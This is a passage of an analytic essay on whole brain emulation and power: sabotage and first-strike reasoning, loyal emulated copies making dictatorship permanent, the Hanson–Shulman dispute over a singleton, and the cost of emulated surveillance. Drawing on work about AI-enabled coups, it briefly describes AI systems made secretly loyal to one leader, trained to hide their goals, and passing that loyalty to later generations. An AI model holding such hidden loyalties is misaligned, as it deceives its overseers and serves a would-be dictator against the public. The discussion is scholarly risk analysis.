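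One weakness of relying on sabotage is that a state must first find its rival's project. Hendrycks and colleagues dismiss a voluntary pause in AI development partly because nobody could verify it, so each side would fear the other's secret projects. The same secrecy could prevent sabotage. Hendrycks and colleagues answer that spying is easy, since a flaw in staff phones or messaging software would be enough at most companies. That may be true of companies, but a government that expected sabotage would guard its most important project more carefully.

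It is also unclear when rivals should act, because research advances gradually and offers no signal as unmistakable as a nuclear attack. Sabotage may start a conflict over harmless work if it comes too early, and will achieve nothing if it comes too late. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves count defining these thresholds among the open-ended problems that technical fixes cannot settle.

Sabotage might work even less well against emulations. Before the first template runs, a project could look like ordinary brain research. After that, its makers can hide copies of the saved state in many places, so destroying their computers only delays them until they can rebuild. An attack would also give the holder a strong motive to disarm whoever was responsible, and a holder that expected an attack would want to strike first.

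States have sometimes held back from attacking in similar situations. The Soviet Union responded to the American nuclear monopoly by building its own bomb. The United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s, according to Hendrycks and colleagues, but did not attack it. These two cases are weak evidence about how states would behave in a race that lasted weeks.

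The threat of sabotage could also lead to a treaty. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that states could use that threat to demand inspections, perhaps by AI systems that read a project's code on site and publish only a verdict. These would be similar to inspections by Shulman's joint teams. A leader that accepted such inspections might keep much of its economic advantage without provoking an attack.

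### How long a lead, and how sure a strike

If a rival starts later but then grows at the same rate as the leader, the leader's output stays larger by a factor of 2^(L/d), where L is the length of the lead and d is the doubling time. To reach ten times its rival's output, the leader needs a lead of about 3.3 doubling times, which is under seven weeks if economies double every two weeks, but about twenty months if they double every six months. The leader would also need time to find its rivals' programmes and build the forces to take them over.

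Even a tenfold lead would not protect the leader's cities from nuclear missiles that survived its first strike. The table gives the chance that the leader destroys all of a rival's weapons, assuming it destroys each one with the same probability, independently of the others.

| Rival's weapons | 90 per cent for each | 99 per cent for each | 99.9 per cent for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 35 per cent | 90 per cent | 99 per cent |
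| 100 | almost zero | 37 per cent | 90 per cent |
| 1,000 | almost zero | almost zero | 37 per cent |

Even a small arsenal is hard to eliminate under these assumptions. The leader would do much better with a breakthrough that worked against every weapon at once. Hendrycks and colleagues mention two such breakthroughs, a way to track submarines throughout the ocean and a missile defence that stopped any retaliation. With either, the rival would get much less protection from spreading its weapons over more sites.

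Suppose the leader believes that if it waits, a rival will catch up and defeat it in a war with probability w. If it strikes now, retaliation gets through with probability r, and the leader considers this h times as bad as losing the later war. Let k be the weight it gives to the deaths its attack would cause, on the same scale. The leader prefers to strike if rh + k < w.

If w is 20 per cent and k is zero, a leader that considers retaliation as bad as defeat would strike only if r, the chance of retaliation, were below 20 per cent. Against 100 weapons, it would have to be about 99.8 per cent sure of destroying each one. If backups make retaliation only a tenth as bad as defeat (h = 0.1), the leader would strike even if retaliation were certain. If Shulman is right about superorganisms, their rivals could lose most of the protection that nuclear deterrence gives them.

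This makes k the main restraint on such a power, and Truman's distaste for preventive war suggests k can be large. In this example, a leader whose k was above 20 per cent would not strike even if certain of winning. If a leader had a low k but still feared retaliation, the decision would depend on r, and so on how many hidden weapons the leader's spies had missed.

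## The case that loyal copies make dictatorship permanent

A ruler whose state had disarmed its rivals could still lose power to his own generals, as many dictators have. Loyal copies might remove that danger by doing the work that now depends on soldiers, police officers and clerks. There might then be nobody inside the state who could stop him, and if no rival state remained, nobody outside it either.

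### Why dictators need people who can refuse

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) gives the fullest recent analysis of how dictators depend on other people. Its subject is advanced AI, but it starts from the fact that no ruler so far has been able to run an army, a civil service or an economy alone. A dictator needs people to carry out his orders, and any of them might refuse, delay, warn the victims or join a rival. The paper cites the political scientist Milan Svolik on autocrats' need for the support of key groups, such as the military, to put their policies into effect.

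One of their examples comes from a democracy. In the "Saturday Night Massacre" of October 1973, President Nixon ordered his attorney general to dismiss the prosecutor investigating the Watergate scandal. The attorney general resigned instead, and so did his deputy, but the next official in line carried out the order. A leader who can keep asking the next official will often find one who is willing, though the resignations badly damaged Nixon.

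Coups show how quickly support can disappear. Davidson and colleagues cite a count of more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010. Sixty troops deposed the president of Dahomey, now Benin, in 1967, and ten soldiers carried out the 1981 coup in Ghana. These small groups won because the rest of the army, which could have beaten them, stayed out of it from fear of bloodshed, political sympathy, confusion, or a belief that the coup had already succeeded.

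### Leipzig and Moscow

On 9 October 1989, about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig against the East German government. Thousands of police, soldiers and militiamen were waiting for them, and four months earlier the Chinese army had shot demonstrators in Beijing. Some militiamen had refused to turn out. Local party officials asked East Berlin for instructions but got no clear answer in time, and the police let the crowd pass. The security forces hesitated more than they mutinied, since nobody had to disobey a final order to shoot. The Berlin Wall opened a month later.

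The forces split in Moscow in August 1991. A committee that included the defence minister and the head of the KGB detained the Soviet president, Mikhail Gorbachev, and sent tanks into the city. Boris Yeltsin, the president of the Russian republic, held out in the parliament building, and a few of the tank crews sent there stayed to protect him. Officers of Alpha, the KGB unit that would have led an assault, balked at attacking, though accounts differ on whether anyone gave them a final order. No assault took place, and the coup collapsed after three days.

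The committee formally controlled the army and the secret police but could not find enough people to storm one building. In both cities, the outcome depended on officers who had to guess what their colleagues would do and whether they themselves would later be held responsible for the deaths.

### What copies would take away

Suppose a ruler orders 100 human soldiers to fire on a crowd, and each has an independent 5 per cent chance of refusing. The chance that at least one refuses is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 99.4 per cent, and one open refusal can encourage others. If the soldiers are copies from one saved state and see nearly the same scene, they will almost always decide alike. The chance of any refusal is then close to 5 per cent, although a refusal would probably involve the whole unit. A ruler could try the order on test copies first and use a different saved state if they refused.

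Leaks would also become rarer. An official who exposes a crime has usually had doubts for months, collected documents and found a journalist to trust. A copy on an eight-hour shift, with no outside channel and no memory of yesterday's files, has little chance to do any of this. The ruler would still need some advisers who remembered their work from day to day, and they could leak.

Human plotters also have to sound out colleagues, any of whom may report them. A ruler can exploit this by rotating commanders and setting rival security services to watch one another, but these precautions weaken his army. If his commanders were copies of a tested officer who had no wish to rule, he could leave them in place for decades.

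A dictator with loyal copies would also have less need to buy support. Dictators give generals and party chiefs money, land and offices because those people could back someone else, but a copy that accepts its role needs only hardware and electricity. Ordinary citizens would lose influence in the same way. Davidson and colleagues compare AI to oil, which makes governments less accountable because they do not need to tax their people. A state that lived on the output of emulations could also ignore a general strike.

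The last threat is the ruler's own death. If he were emulated, the state could restart him from a stored snapshot whenever an accident or an assassin destroyed the running copy, and no heir would need to take over.

### What carries over from artificial intelligence

Davidson and colleagues worry about AI systems openly loyal to one leader, systems with hidden loyalties, and a few people having sole access to the best systems. Nobody has yet staged a coup by these means, so they rely mostly on scenarios and historical parallels. For hidden loyalties, they also cite experiments in which researchers trained AI systems to conceal their true goals, though they describe this deception as basic and easy to discover.

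Their argument about open loyalty applies almost unchanged to emulations, because it depends only on having workers who can replace people and who obey one person. They add that a ruler could later replace even the allies who helped him seize power. Emulations could also replace those allies, so a would-be dictator's human supporters would have good reason to think about this risk while he still needed them.

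Hidden loyalty would spread differently among emulations than among AI systems. In their example, the head of an AI company tells his AI systems to make the next generation secretly loyal to him, and each generation passes the loyalty on until it reaches the army's robots. Emulation does not need this chain, because copies of one scanned traitor are enough to fill an army. But an AI developer can train loyalty into a system, whereas the maker of an emulation mostly has to find someone already loyal or alter a mind that nobody fully understands.

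Much of their case also rests on AI systems that surpass the best human experts at hacking, weapons design and political strategy. An emulation of a colonel might think faster than the colonel, but it would be no cleverer. There may also be fewer emulations than AI systems at first. They estimate that the largest AI company in 2030 could run between 1 million and 10 billion human-level systems if these were as efficient as the brain. An emulation would probably need more computing power, since it has to reproduce how a brain works as well as what it can do.

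A would-be dictator would not have to replace everyone, however. A few thousand copies could guard the palace, the broadcasters and the main barracks while human units elsewhere waited to see who won. The early period, when copies hold only a few posts, is therefore more dangerous than one would expect from their numbers, and it is also the last time human officers could refuse to be replaced.

### How totalitarian states ended

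The economist Bryan Caplan asked whether a dictatorship could last indefinitely in "The Totalitarian Threat", a chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008). By "totalitarian" he means governments that try to change human behaviour radically, which takes mass terror. Ordinary authoritarian governments demand less of their subjects and have often lasted a long time.

The main totalitarian states were short-lived, and Caplan mostly concludes that this was lucky rather than inevitable. Nazi Germany fell only because it lost a war. Hitler faced no serious opposition at home, and his generals wanted a less aggressive foreign policy, so Caplan sees every reason to think he could have ruled for life.

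Stalin and Mao ruled until they died, but their successors changed course. Khrushchev released most of the slave labourers and let some victims publish their stories, which demoralised the party. Hardliners removed him, but as they aged, reliable veterans of the Stalin years became hard to find. In 1985 they chose Gorbachev, who was 54, and he lost control of his moderate reforms. In China, Deng Xiaoping won a brief power struggle after Mao's death in 1976 and moved towards a market economy.

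Caplan thinks communist countries reformed because their new leaders were no longer willing to sacrifice lives and wealth for communism, largely because they could see that people in freer countries were richer and happier. Senior officials travelled most and so lost faith first. He rejects the explanation that communism had become unworkable, since communist rule was most secure when Stalin and Mao were starving millions of people, and reform began when conditions were comparatively good.

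A regime can shut out such comparisons, as North Korea and communist Albania did, but it then falls behind its neighbours and may become easy to conquer. Caplan regards this as the basic dilemma of totalitarian governments, which need ideas from the outside world but cannot safely let their future leaders see the societies that produce them.

The Soviet collapse suggests that a change of leader was not enough to end the dictatorship. Hardliners seized the government back in August 1991, but they failed because too few soldiers would fight for them. With an army of copies of a convinced Stalinist officer, they might have won, and Gorbachev's reforms would have been a temporary interruption of the dictatorship. Caplan warns that there are few cases to learn from, and he counts the linked collapses of the Soviet bloc as basically one.

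### A world with nothing to compare

The dilemma disappears if there is no freer country left. A totalitarian world government could stagnate without falling behind anyone, and its officials would have no direct evidence of a better way to live. Caplan thinks a world divided among a few totalitarian states would also be more stable than the twentieth century was. In Orwell's *1984*, constant war between three such states helps keep each in power. The main danger to such a world would be secession, since a new country might liberalise and make the others look bad.

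Emulation could also make dictatorship permanent by treaty, without a singleton. Davidson and colleagues mention that dictators of separate states might sign permanent agreements not to interfere with one another. The same joint inspection teams that could keep rivals from cheating on a weapons ban could also enforce a promise not to shelter refugees or broadcast across the border.

Caplan expects better surveillance to add little to a dictatorship's control, because the Soviet Union after Stalin kept its people afraid by jailing a few thousand dissidents a year. The main threat to the regime came from secret sceptics inside the party. He worries more about brain scans that could expose them, drugs and genetic screening that could make people docile, and medicine that could keep a leader alive. He does not discuss emulation, which might do nearly all of this by letting a state test its officials'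 convictions, preserve those convictions and keep an emulation of the leader running.

*AGI and Lock-in* casts doubt on the importance of a long-lived leader. It reports an analysis by Anders Sandberg that found ending ageing would keep the average dictator in power for only four more years, evidently because most lose power in other ways first.

But a cure for ageing would matter much more to a dictator whose army could not rebel. Suppose rivals have a one in 12 chance of overthrowing a dictator in any year, and old age or illness has a one in 24 chance of ending his rule. The combined chance is about one in eight, so he lasts eight years on average. If a cure for ageing removed only the second risk, he would last 12 years, the same gain of four years that Sandberg found. If only the risk of overthrow disappeared, he would last 24. If both disappeared, only defeat from outside or his own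 decision could end his rule. The real chances vary with time and place.

Caplan estimates a 5 per cent chance that a totalitarian world government will arise in the next thousand years and last at least another thousand. His estimate rises to 25 per cent if the number of countries falls to one, and drops to 0.1 per cent if it doesn't fall at all. If the number could only fall to one or not fall at all, his figures would imply about a 20 per cent chance of a single world state. He presents these estimates as guesses meant to clarify debate, and they do not account for copied officials.

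He expects any world government to begin democratically, because modern communications make it "highly implausible" that the first country with a breakthrough could keep it long enough to subdue the rest. If he is right, the danger comes later, when a government that everyone joined voluntarily turns totalitarian with no outside world left to correct it.

Shulman, citing Caplan's chapter, warns that an "ideologically uniform" army, bureaucracy and police could make totalitarianism permanent. He considers this an existential risk, one that could permanently and drastically limit the future of intelligent life. To prevent it, he proposes shaping the character of the earliest emulations through careful selection, testing and cultivation. This assumes that the people selecting them want a free society.

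### Would a ruler's copies obey him?

The most obvious person for a ruler to copy is himself, because he knows his own opinions and may trust nobody else. But *AGI and Lock-in* points out that human goals are partly about oneself, so copies of one brain could come into conflict as each pursued its own happiness. Conflict is especially likely when the original wants to rule, because only one copy can hold the top post.

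Suppose a dictator scans his brain and starts a thousand copies. Each remembers winning power and expects to keep it, but only one will rule. The other 999 will work as guards, police chiefs and censors, and be deleted at the end of the day. A copy that values ruling at 100, its assigned work at 10 and a failed plot at 0 will rebel whenever it thinks the chance of success is above 10 per cent. The original may have won power by taking a similar gamble, and every copy inherits his willingness to take such risks.

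The copies would also be unusually good conspirators. Human plotters fail partly because they cannot tell who will join them, but a copy can get a good idea of what the others will do by asking what it would do itself. If one copy thinks noon is the best time to act, hundreds probably do too. Each could also impersonate the ruler, because it knows his passwords and how he speaks.

The copies would then have to settle which of them should rule, and none could claim to be more genuine than the others. Since scanning destroys the brain, there would be no biological original to appeal to. They might agree to take turns, each ruling for a day before being deleted, but whichever copy was in power would have a strong reason to cancel the handover.

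Before the scan, the ruler could learn to care more about his regime than about his own place in it. Shulman gives a reason for people to prepare themselves this way for their future copies. A ruler who managed it would make a much safer template, though someone who could put a cause above his own power might not have become a dictator.

### Who holds the saved states

Copies of a loyal officer avoid most of this trouble, because he never expected to be in charge. But he stays loyal to the ruler he remembers, so the state might have to reset the ruler every week to match that memory. A frozen ruler served by frozen officers would last longest but would deal poorly with anything new. This arrangement would suit the situation Caplan fears most, in which the regime has no competitors and stagnation does it no harm.

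Such a regime still depends on whoever controls the archive. A technician who replaces one file can change the whole army overnight. If the ruler dies, the people who decide which snapshot of him to start can pick the version that suits them, perhaps one from before he began to distrust them.

Davidson and colleagues suggest safeguards against similar tampering with AI, such as splitting the work between teams and storing a digital fingerprint of each system in several safe places. A dictator could copy these measures. But if any three of five keyholders can start a new template, those three can remove him. If he keeps all five keys himself, someone must use them on his behalf when he is dead or switched off. He needs the cooperation of five people instead of thousands, but he must still keep those five satisfied or afraid.

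The dictator could fill the five posts with copies, but they would come from the archive they guard. A LessWrong reader raised a related objection in a comment on *AI-enabled coups*, that someone who takes power through AI systems has to trust them, because he cannot easily use humans to control them at the same time. For emulations, this means that one undetected flaw in the template or the archive could end his rule suddenly. The next ruler would inherit the same system, so a palace coup of this kind might replace the dictator without ending the dictatorship.

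### Copies sworn to a constitution

The method does not require a dictator. The officials could be copies of people who would refuse anyone's order to fire on a peaceful crowd, and they would keep refusing long after human officers had become used to a new regime. *AGI and Lock-in* describes restarting stored minds to judge doubtful cases, and those minds could rule on what "preserving democracy" means. An institution could also resist every change except those it accepts as legitimate, such as the result of a vote.

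The three kinds of copies would behave differently in the same crises:

| | Copies of the ruler | Copies of a loyal officer | Copies sworn to a constitution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordered to shoot peaceful protesters | Obey while they accept their place | Obey | Refuse if the text clearly forbids it |
| Likeliest way to lose control of them | Their own ambition | Forged orders or a changed archive | A clever reading of the text |
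| When the ruler dies or changes | Each copy can claim to succeed him | Loyalty becomes uncertain | They serve the next lawful holder |

Davidson and colleagues recommend that AI systems follow the law, that no one person control enough of them to stage a coup, and that armies buy them from several independent developers. For emulations, the equivalent would be to have different parties or branches of government choose the templates. Examiners would also have to test whether each clan would act to stop another's coup, since coups often succeed because others stand aside. This is harder to judge than whether a clan would join a coup.

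These arrangements protect better against a sudden seizure of power than against a slow one. Davidson and colleagues describe backsliding, in which an elected leader removes the checks on his power by working within the political system, and give Venezuela, Hungary and Poland as examples. Copies sworn to follow the law might faithfully enforce each step. A copy that forgets everything at the end of its shift would also have trouble noticing a pattern that takes ten years to develop. Davidson and colleagues propose logging AI activity and reviewing it later, because some misuse becomes visible only over many sessions.

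Perfect obedience to a good constitution can also cause harm. The United States Constitution required the return of escaped slaves until the country abolished slavery in 1865, and some Northern juries refused to convict people who had helped slaves escape. A police force and courts staffed by copies sworn to that text would have returned every escaped slave they could find.

Leaders might accept limits of this kind out of self-interest. Davidson and colleagues argue that even powerful people have reason to prevent coups while they don't know who will be able to stage one. A president who expects his opponents to govern after him has the same reason to want copies loyal to the law. That reason weakens once he is confident he will never leave office, so the templates would have to be chosen before anyone had enough copies to be sure of staying in power.

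The old saved states could help later generations notice backsliding. A court could restart a copy of a judge saved in the year of the founding, describe the present system to her and ask whether it was still the one she had sworn to defend. Because she had missed the gradual steps, she would see the whole change at once. But reforms that voters had freely chosen would shock her just as much, so a living person would have to decide when to overrule her.

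## The case that no singleton forms

A permanent global dictatorship would need a clan, or an alliance of clans, strong enough to govern everyone. Robin Hanson doubts that loyalty among copies would make any clan or alliance that powerful. In his reply to Shulman on Overcoming Bias, he accepts that emulations might work in somewhat larger organisations than people do now, but sees no reason for any organisation to grow to cover the planet.

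### Why shared values stay small

Hanson draws his evidence from nature and business. The parts of an animal's brain share their aims much more fully than the members of a family or a species do. Teams and firms get more loyalty from their members than nations do, and the world as a whole gets hardly any. In both nature and business, the winners of competition have often enforced loyalty in small groups but achieved much less of it in large ones.

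Copying is new, so the pattern might not hold for emulations. Hanson thinks Shulman pictures a mind's values as a small file that every part of a huge organisation could consult with almost no effort. He doubts that anyone can separate values from the rest of a large mind so neatly. A customs officer's idea of fairness, for example, depends on what she has learned about smugglers and honest traders. If one copy of her spends a year at a port and another a year at an airport, their ideas of fairness may diverge. Finding and correcting such differences across a large organisation could take a lot of work.

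He also suspects that making a mind even more loyal would reduce some other quality, such as mental agility, because genetic and cultural evolution have been adapting people to loyal teams for a very long time.

Shared values don't guarantee good coordination either. Two copies who both want to keep a city's lights on can cause a blackout if each takes a different power station offline on the same day. A published repair schedule can prevent this, even among strangers who don't care about each other.

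### Property, contracts and clans

Most of the gains Shulman expects from loyalty come from moving hardware quickly to whichever copy will use it best. Hanson thinks property, contracts and trade can do the same more cheaply. Farmers who got too little from their land have long gone hungry, and more efficient farmers have often displaced them, without anyone sacrificing himself for a common cause. An emulation could similarly agree, before it was copied, to end when it could no longer pay for its hardware. Clans would need courts anyway to stop them robbing and enslaving one another, and using those courts to settle disputes inside a clan would cost little compared with keeping millions of minds devoted to the same goal.

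Shulman had already argued that the courts would struggle with piracy. A firm might spend a fortune training an excellent engineer, only for a thief to copy her and sell her work for little more than the cost of renting the hardware. Labour would be a much larger share of business costs than software is today, so pirating workers would be more tempting than pirating any program. He also expects enforcing copyright to raise serious ethical difficulties, presumably because the illegal copy is also a person. Members of a loyal clan, by contrast, could refuse to multiply beyond the number that suited the clan.

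Hanson's 2016 book *The Age of Em* describes a world of clans without a world government. He expects most emulations to be copies of a few hundred unusually productive people. Copies of the same person would form a clan, trusting and advising one another, but they would mostly work in teams with members of other clans, for competing firms, in a small number of very dense cities. If there were 300 clans of similar size, each would make up a third of one per cent of the population. A clan with members in every city and in rival firms would have influence everywhere but no territory from which to conquer the rest.

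Governing such cities would still be awkward. If every emulation had one vote, whoever could afford the most copies on election day would win, so a city might have to give votes to clans or weight votes by hardware. But the book cannot show that no singleton would form, because Hanson chose a scenario with strong competition and little regulation.

### One goal, many trades

Hanson's objection that specialised copies cannot easily be merged assumes a clan that keeps one central mind and allows only brief copies of it. In such a clan, the copy that does best on average may be much worse at each task than a specialist. Bostrom answers in chapter 11 of *Superintelligence* that a superorganism needs a common goal but not a common template. Alex_Altair and Kaj_Sotala likewise define the term broadly enough to include scans of many different people. A superorganism could also consist of copies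 of one template who become surgeons, lawyers and engineers and never merge again, as long as they keep serving the same cause.

This lets the clan specialise, but examiners must then test each branch separately. Suppose they give every new snapshot 30,000 trials, each lasting a full shift, and the snapshot then serves for thirty days before its knowledge is out of date. With three shifts a day, each post uses 90 copies in that time.

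| Posts filled from one snapshot | Shifts worked in thirty days | Testing as a share of the work |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 90,000,000 | 0.03 per cent |
| 10,000 | 900,000 | 3 per cent |
| 1,000 | 90,000 | 33 per cent |
| 100 | 9,000 | 333 per cent |

Resetting emulations to a loyal snapshot adds almost nothing to the cost of a million identical police officers, but it is ruinously expensive for a hundred researchers in a narrow field. The clan could cut the cost to about 3 per cent by using the same snapshot of the researchers for ten years, but they would then forget every discovery made since it was taken. It could also let them work for years without resets and accept that their values might drift. Hanson's solution is to hire researchers from other clans.

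So a superorganism's advantage would probably be greatest in policing, soldiering and routine work, and smallest in research. Hanson allows for something like this. He added to his reply that training would have a natural efficient scale, where copies of one intensely trained emulation do all the work in some range of tasks, and that these copies would find it somewhat easier to agree on values. He saw no reason for this to lead to much more coordination on larger scales. His critics can answer that a clan that dominated soldiering alone might not need to dominate anything else.

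### Growth and conquest

Shulman's further argument does not depend on whether superorganisms are efficient in every trade. A country that restricts deletion or copying to protect individual emulations might slow its economy. If economies double every few weeks, a less regulated country could soon hold most of the world's economic and military power. Its rivals might drop their own rules to avoid this, or the less regulated country might spread its values by influence or force.

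If the rivals drop their rules in time, though, competition produces a world of many superorganisms rather than a single winner. Much depends on whether rivals can copy the leader's methods. Shulman distinguishes between saving workers at their peak, which might raise output once by a fixed factor, and repeated experiments in training, which might raise it again and again. Anyone can adopt the first practice, but some training methods might work only on the brain they were developed for. A clan that found many such methods would build a lead that others could not match without stealing its template.

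War could also enlarge an organisation beyond its most efficient size. A firm that grows too big loses customers to smaller rivals, but an empire that has disarmed its neighbours can waste a lot before anyone can punish it. In such a war, Shulman's superorganisms would accept losses that self-concerned individuals would find unbearable. Hanson does not dispute that coordination brings huge gains in war, but he doubts how far it requires shared values. Conscript armies whose members disagreed about almost everything have won many wars.

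His reply also leaves out the last step of Shulman's paper. Shulman expects distinct superorganisms to join a singleton by inspecting each other with mixed teams, so he does not need one clan to outgrow all the others. Evidence that values spread badly beyond a clan does not count against this proposal, because Shulman already assumes that the clans distrust each other.

### When one attacker can beat everyone

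The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein give a formal account, in *The Polarity Problem*, of when a contest ends with one power or with several. They write about artificial general intelligence, but the same quantities matter for rival emulation powers. Let A be the time the leader needs to prepare an attack that would permanently disable a rival, D the time the rival needs to prepare a complete defence, and L the rival's lag behind the leader. The leader can attack at time A, and the rival is safe from time L + D. The leader therefore ends up alone if

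A < L + D.

The time each needs to develop the basic technology drops out, because both have to spend it.

This inequality favours the leader. Even if defence is as quick as attack, any lag at all lets the leader win. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein show that someone who expects lags of months, attacks that take only days and defences about twice as quick should put the chance of a single survivor at 92 per cent or more. In another example, the average lag is 15 days, an attack takes about 30 days and a defence about 3, with some uncertainty about each. The chance of a single survivor is then only about 0.3 per cent.

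They think that attack may often be quicker, at least when both sides invest little. If a computer system has 100 flaws and each side finds one at random, the attacker's flaw has a 99 per cent chance of still being open. But if the defender has found and repaired nearly all of them, the attacker has few left to use. Emulation might shift the balance towards defence, since a government could set a million copies of its best programmer to search its own systems for flaws.

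More rivals also make a single survivor less likely. Suppose the leader needs 20 days to disarm one rival, and each rival is 15 days behind the leader and needs another 10 to build a defence, so it has one by day 25. A leader with one rival wins. A leader with three rivals could attack them in turn, but it would disarm only the first before the other two had defences. If it divided its forces and attacked all three at once, each attack might take 60 days, which is also too long.

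Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein then consider how bad failure would be for the leader. If it values sole rule at 100, leaving its rivals alone at 50 and a failed attack at 0, it should attack when its chance of success is above 50 per cent. If retaliation lowers the value of a failed attack to −100, the chance has to be above 75 per cent. A leader with an independent 80 per cent chance against each rival would attack one rival in both cases. Its chance of beating three is about 51 per cent, so the threat of retaliation would stop it.

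A power that does not know whether it leads is even more cautious. Suppose an attack takes twelve months to prepare and a defence takes one, and one of two powers is six months ahead. The leader could risk preparing an attack in the hope that its rival had neglected its defences, because its own attack would be ready first. The lagging power would risk destruction while it was still preparing an attack, but it could finish a defence five months before the leader was ready to attack. A power that might be in either position is therefore safer building a defence. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein conclude that uncertainty about who leads makes it more likely that several powers survive. This uncertainty would make little difference, however, if attacks came too quickly for a lagging power to finish its defence.

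Inspections could remove that uncertainty and let the leader learn that it can win. In Fearon's model, better information helps to prevent war because the parties can then find a bargain. But Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein leave bargaining out of their model, arguing that the leader could take any concessions and attack anyway. If the parties could make binding promises, better information would again help to prevent war. So rivals would do well to agree on how to enforce a treaty before they reveal how far ahead or behind they are.

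The model is also rather too simple for emulation powers, because it treats a completed defence as perfect and a successful attack as final. Hidden saved states could let a defeated power start again. Nuclear missiles do not count as a defence in the model, since they increase the victor's losses without preventing victory.

### A world government by other routes

Hanson doubts that loyal copies would create a singleton, but he is less confident that nothing else will. In *Beware Competent World Govt*, he writes that a world government seems "pretty likely eventually", partly because people are so eager to decide their future together. He has worried that such a government might rot, lead civilization to suicide, or forbid the settlement of space. He adds a danger he thinks he overlooked, that it might be very good at pursuing bad goals. One way to get a government like that would be futarchy,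 his own proposal that people vote on goals and betting markets pick the policies most likely to achieve them.

In *Will World Government Rot?*, Hanson observes that some systems improve and grow with time while others decay and die, and suggests that global governance may make the whole world system more prone to decay. Resettable officials would not become tired or corrupt, but laws and procedures would still pile up around them. Decay might break a singleton into several powers again, or it might leave a bad singleton in place for a very long time, with no healthier neighbour to overtake it.

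People who fear a singleton cannot prevent one by appointing an agency to break up any alliance that threatens to unite the world. The agency would need more power than any alliance, which would make it a singleton in Bostrom's sense. A lasting division of power would have to come from the balance between the powers themselves.

### How the cost of loyalty grows

The dispute between Hanson and Shulman depends largely on how much output per copy a clan must devote to keeping its members' aims aligned as it grows, which people could measure once emulations existed. Suppose each tenfold increase in size raises output per copy by 3 percentage points. If alignment takes 2 per cent of output at any size, growth always raises net output per copy. If it instead takes 0.1 per cent at a thousand copies and that share doubles with each tenfold increase, it reaches 3.2 per cent at a hundred million copies.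 The next tenfold increase would take another 3.2 points for a gain of 3, so the clan does best at a hundred million, and a world of ten billion emulations would have room for a hundred such clans.

Examiners could estimate how much effort it takes to keep a clan in agreement by branching one template into several trades, letting the branches work for a month, a year and five years, and then giving them all the same decisions about the clan's future. Hanson's case would be stronger if the branches disagreed more the longer they had been apart, and bringing them back into line took more effort in larger clans. Shulman's case would be stronger if a few standard tests kept the disagreement small in clans of every size. Comparing firms would be a rougher test. If firms that staffed every post from one clan regularly beat firms with mixed staff, in research as well as routine work, loyalty would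 be worth more than Hanson thinks.

Governments would need different measurements to judge the danger of conquest, and they could start collecting them before any emulation ran. To estimate the lag, they could record how long each major discovery in brain scanning or chip design took to reach a rival laboratory. They could also run exercises to compare how quickly some teams break into a system with how quickly others secure it.

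## Whether emulated watchers could see enough

Separate powers need to know what their rivals are building, and any authority above them has to catch rule-breakers. Shulman thinks copies could do both, with up to one emulated official for each of a country's other residents and joint inspection teams testing every citizen of the world. In chapter 11 of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom allows that monitoring costs might plummet, but he doubts they will fall on balance, because people with something to hide will also have better technology.

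### The computing power of one watcher

*Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) estimates how many arithmetic operations a second (FLOPS) a computer would need to emulate a human brain at different levels of detail. In a spiking neural network, each neuron is a simple unit that fires when its total input is high enough, and the computer updates 10¹⁵ connections a thousand times a second. An electrophysiological model divides each neuron into about ten thousand compartments and tracks the electrical state of each one. A metabolic model also tracks about a hundred chemicals in every compartment. AI Impacts (2015), a project that collects such estimates, reports that participants in the workshop behind the study considered these three levels the most plausible.

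There is no agreed figure for the world's total computing power. The chips best suited to running emulations are probably the ones companies buy for artificial intelligence. In 2026 their combined capacity equalled that of tens of millions of Nvidia H100s, each of which does about 10¹⁵ low-precision operations a second. That puts the world's capacity somewhere between 10²² and 10²³ FLOPS. The table uses the higher figure.

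| Level of detail | FLOPS for one emulation | Emulations the world could run | Capacity needed for eight billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spiking network | 10¹⁸ | 100,000 | 80,000 times the world's |
| Electrophysiology | 10²² | 10 | 800 million times |
| Metabolism | 10²⁵ | one, at a hundredth of human speed | 800 billion times |

The gap is so wide that a tenfold error in the world total hardly matters. Sandberg and Bostrom call their inputs "quite debatable", and the inputs they list for the spiking network multiply to 10¹⁹, ten times their published total.

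They also found that the computing power a dollar buys had been growing tenfold every 3.7 to 6.4 years. If that continued and the world spent a constant amount on computers, it could run eight billion spiking-network watchers in 18 to 31 years, and eight billion electrophysiological ones in 33 to 57 years. The faster rate has proved too optimistic. At that rate, $1 million would have bought enough computing for one spiking-network emulation by 2019, but in 2026 the thousand or so chips required still cost tens of millions of dollars.

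Memory may be an even tighter limit. Sandberg and Bostrom estimate that a spiking-network emulation needs 8,000 terabytes. An H100 holds 80 gigabytes, so the emulation would need 100,000 chips to hold it, though only a thousand to run it fast enough. Copies of one template on the same machine could share the description of their wiring, which takes up half the memory. Engineers could also use slower, cheaper memory, but the watchers would then run more slowly.

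Software that did a watcher's job without copying a brain might need far less computing power. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS* quotes the engineer Eric Drexler's conclusion that computers doing about 10¹⁵ operations a second already exceed the brain's basic functional capacity. Eight billion such watchers would need only 80 times the world's computing capacity. A government that trusted artificial watchers could therefore have one for every resident decades before it could with emulations.

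### Watching some of the time

A government could also watch each person only part of the time, or have ordinary software pick out suspicious moments for the watchers to review.

| Coverage of eight billion people | Watchers running at once | Capacity needed, spiking network | Capacity needed, electrophysiology |
|---|---|---|---|
| One watcher per 1,000 people | 8 million | 80 times the world's | 800,000 times |
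| One hour per person per year | 910,000 | 9 times | 91,000 times |
| One minute per person per year | 15,000 | 0.15 times | 1,500 times |

Only one minute a year, at the coarsest level of detail, fits within 2026 capacity. A minute might be enough if the software picked the right one, but a violation that the software fails to flag never reaches a watcher. A cheat therefore needs to fool only the software, and its quality matters much more than the skill and loyalty of the emulations.

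The figures change if most residents are emulations, because a watcher then needs about as much computing power as the person it watches, whatever the level of detail. One watcher per resident would take half of all the hardware, and one per thousand residents would take 0.1 per cent. A power that gave up half its hardware would fall behind a rival that did not, so it would probably agree only if the rival did the same.

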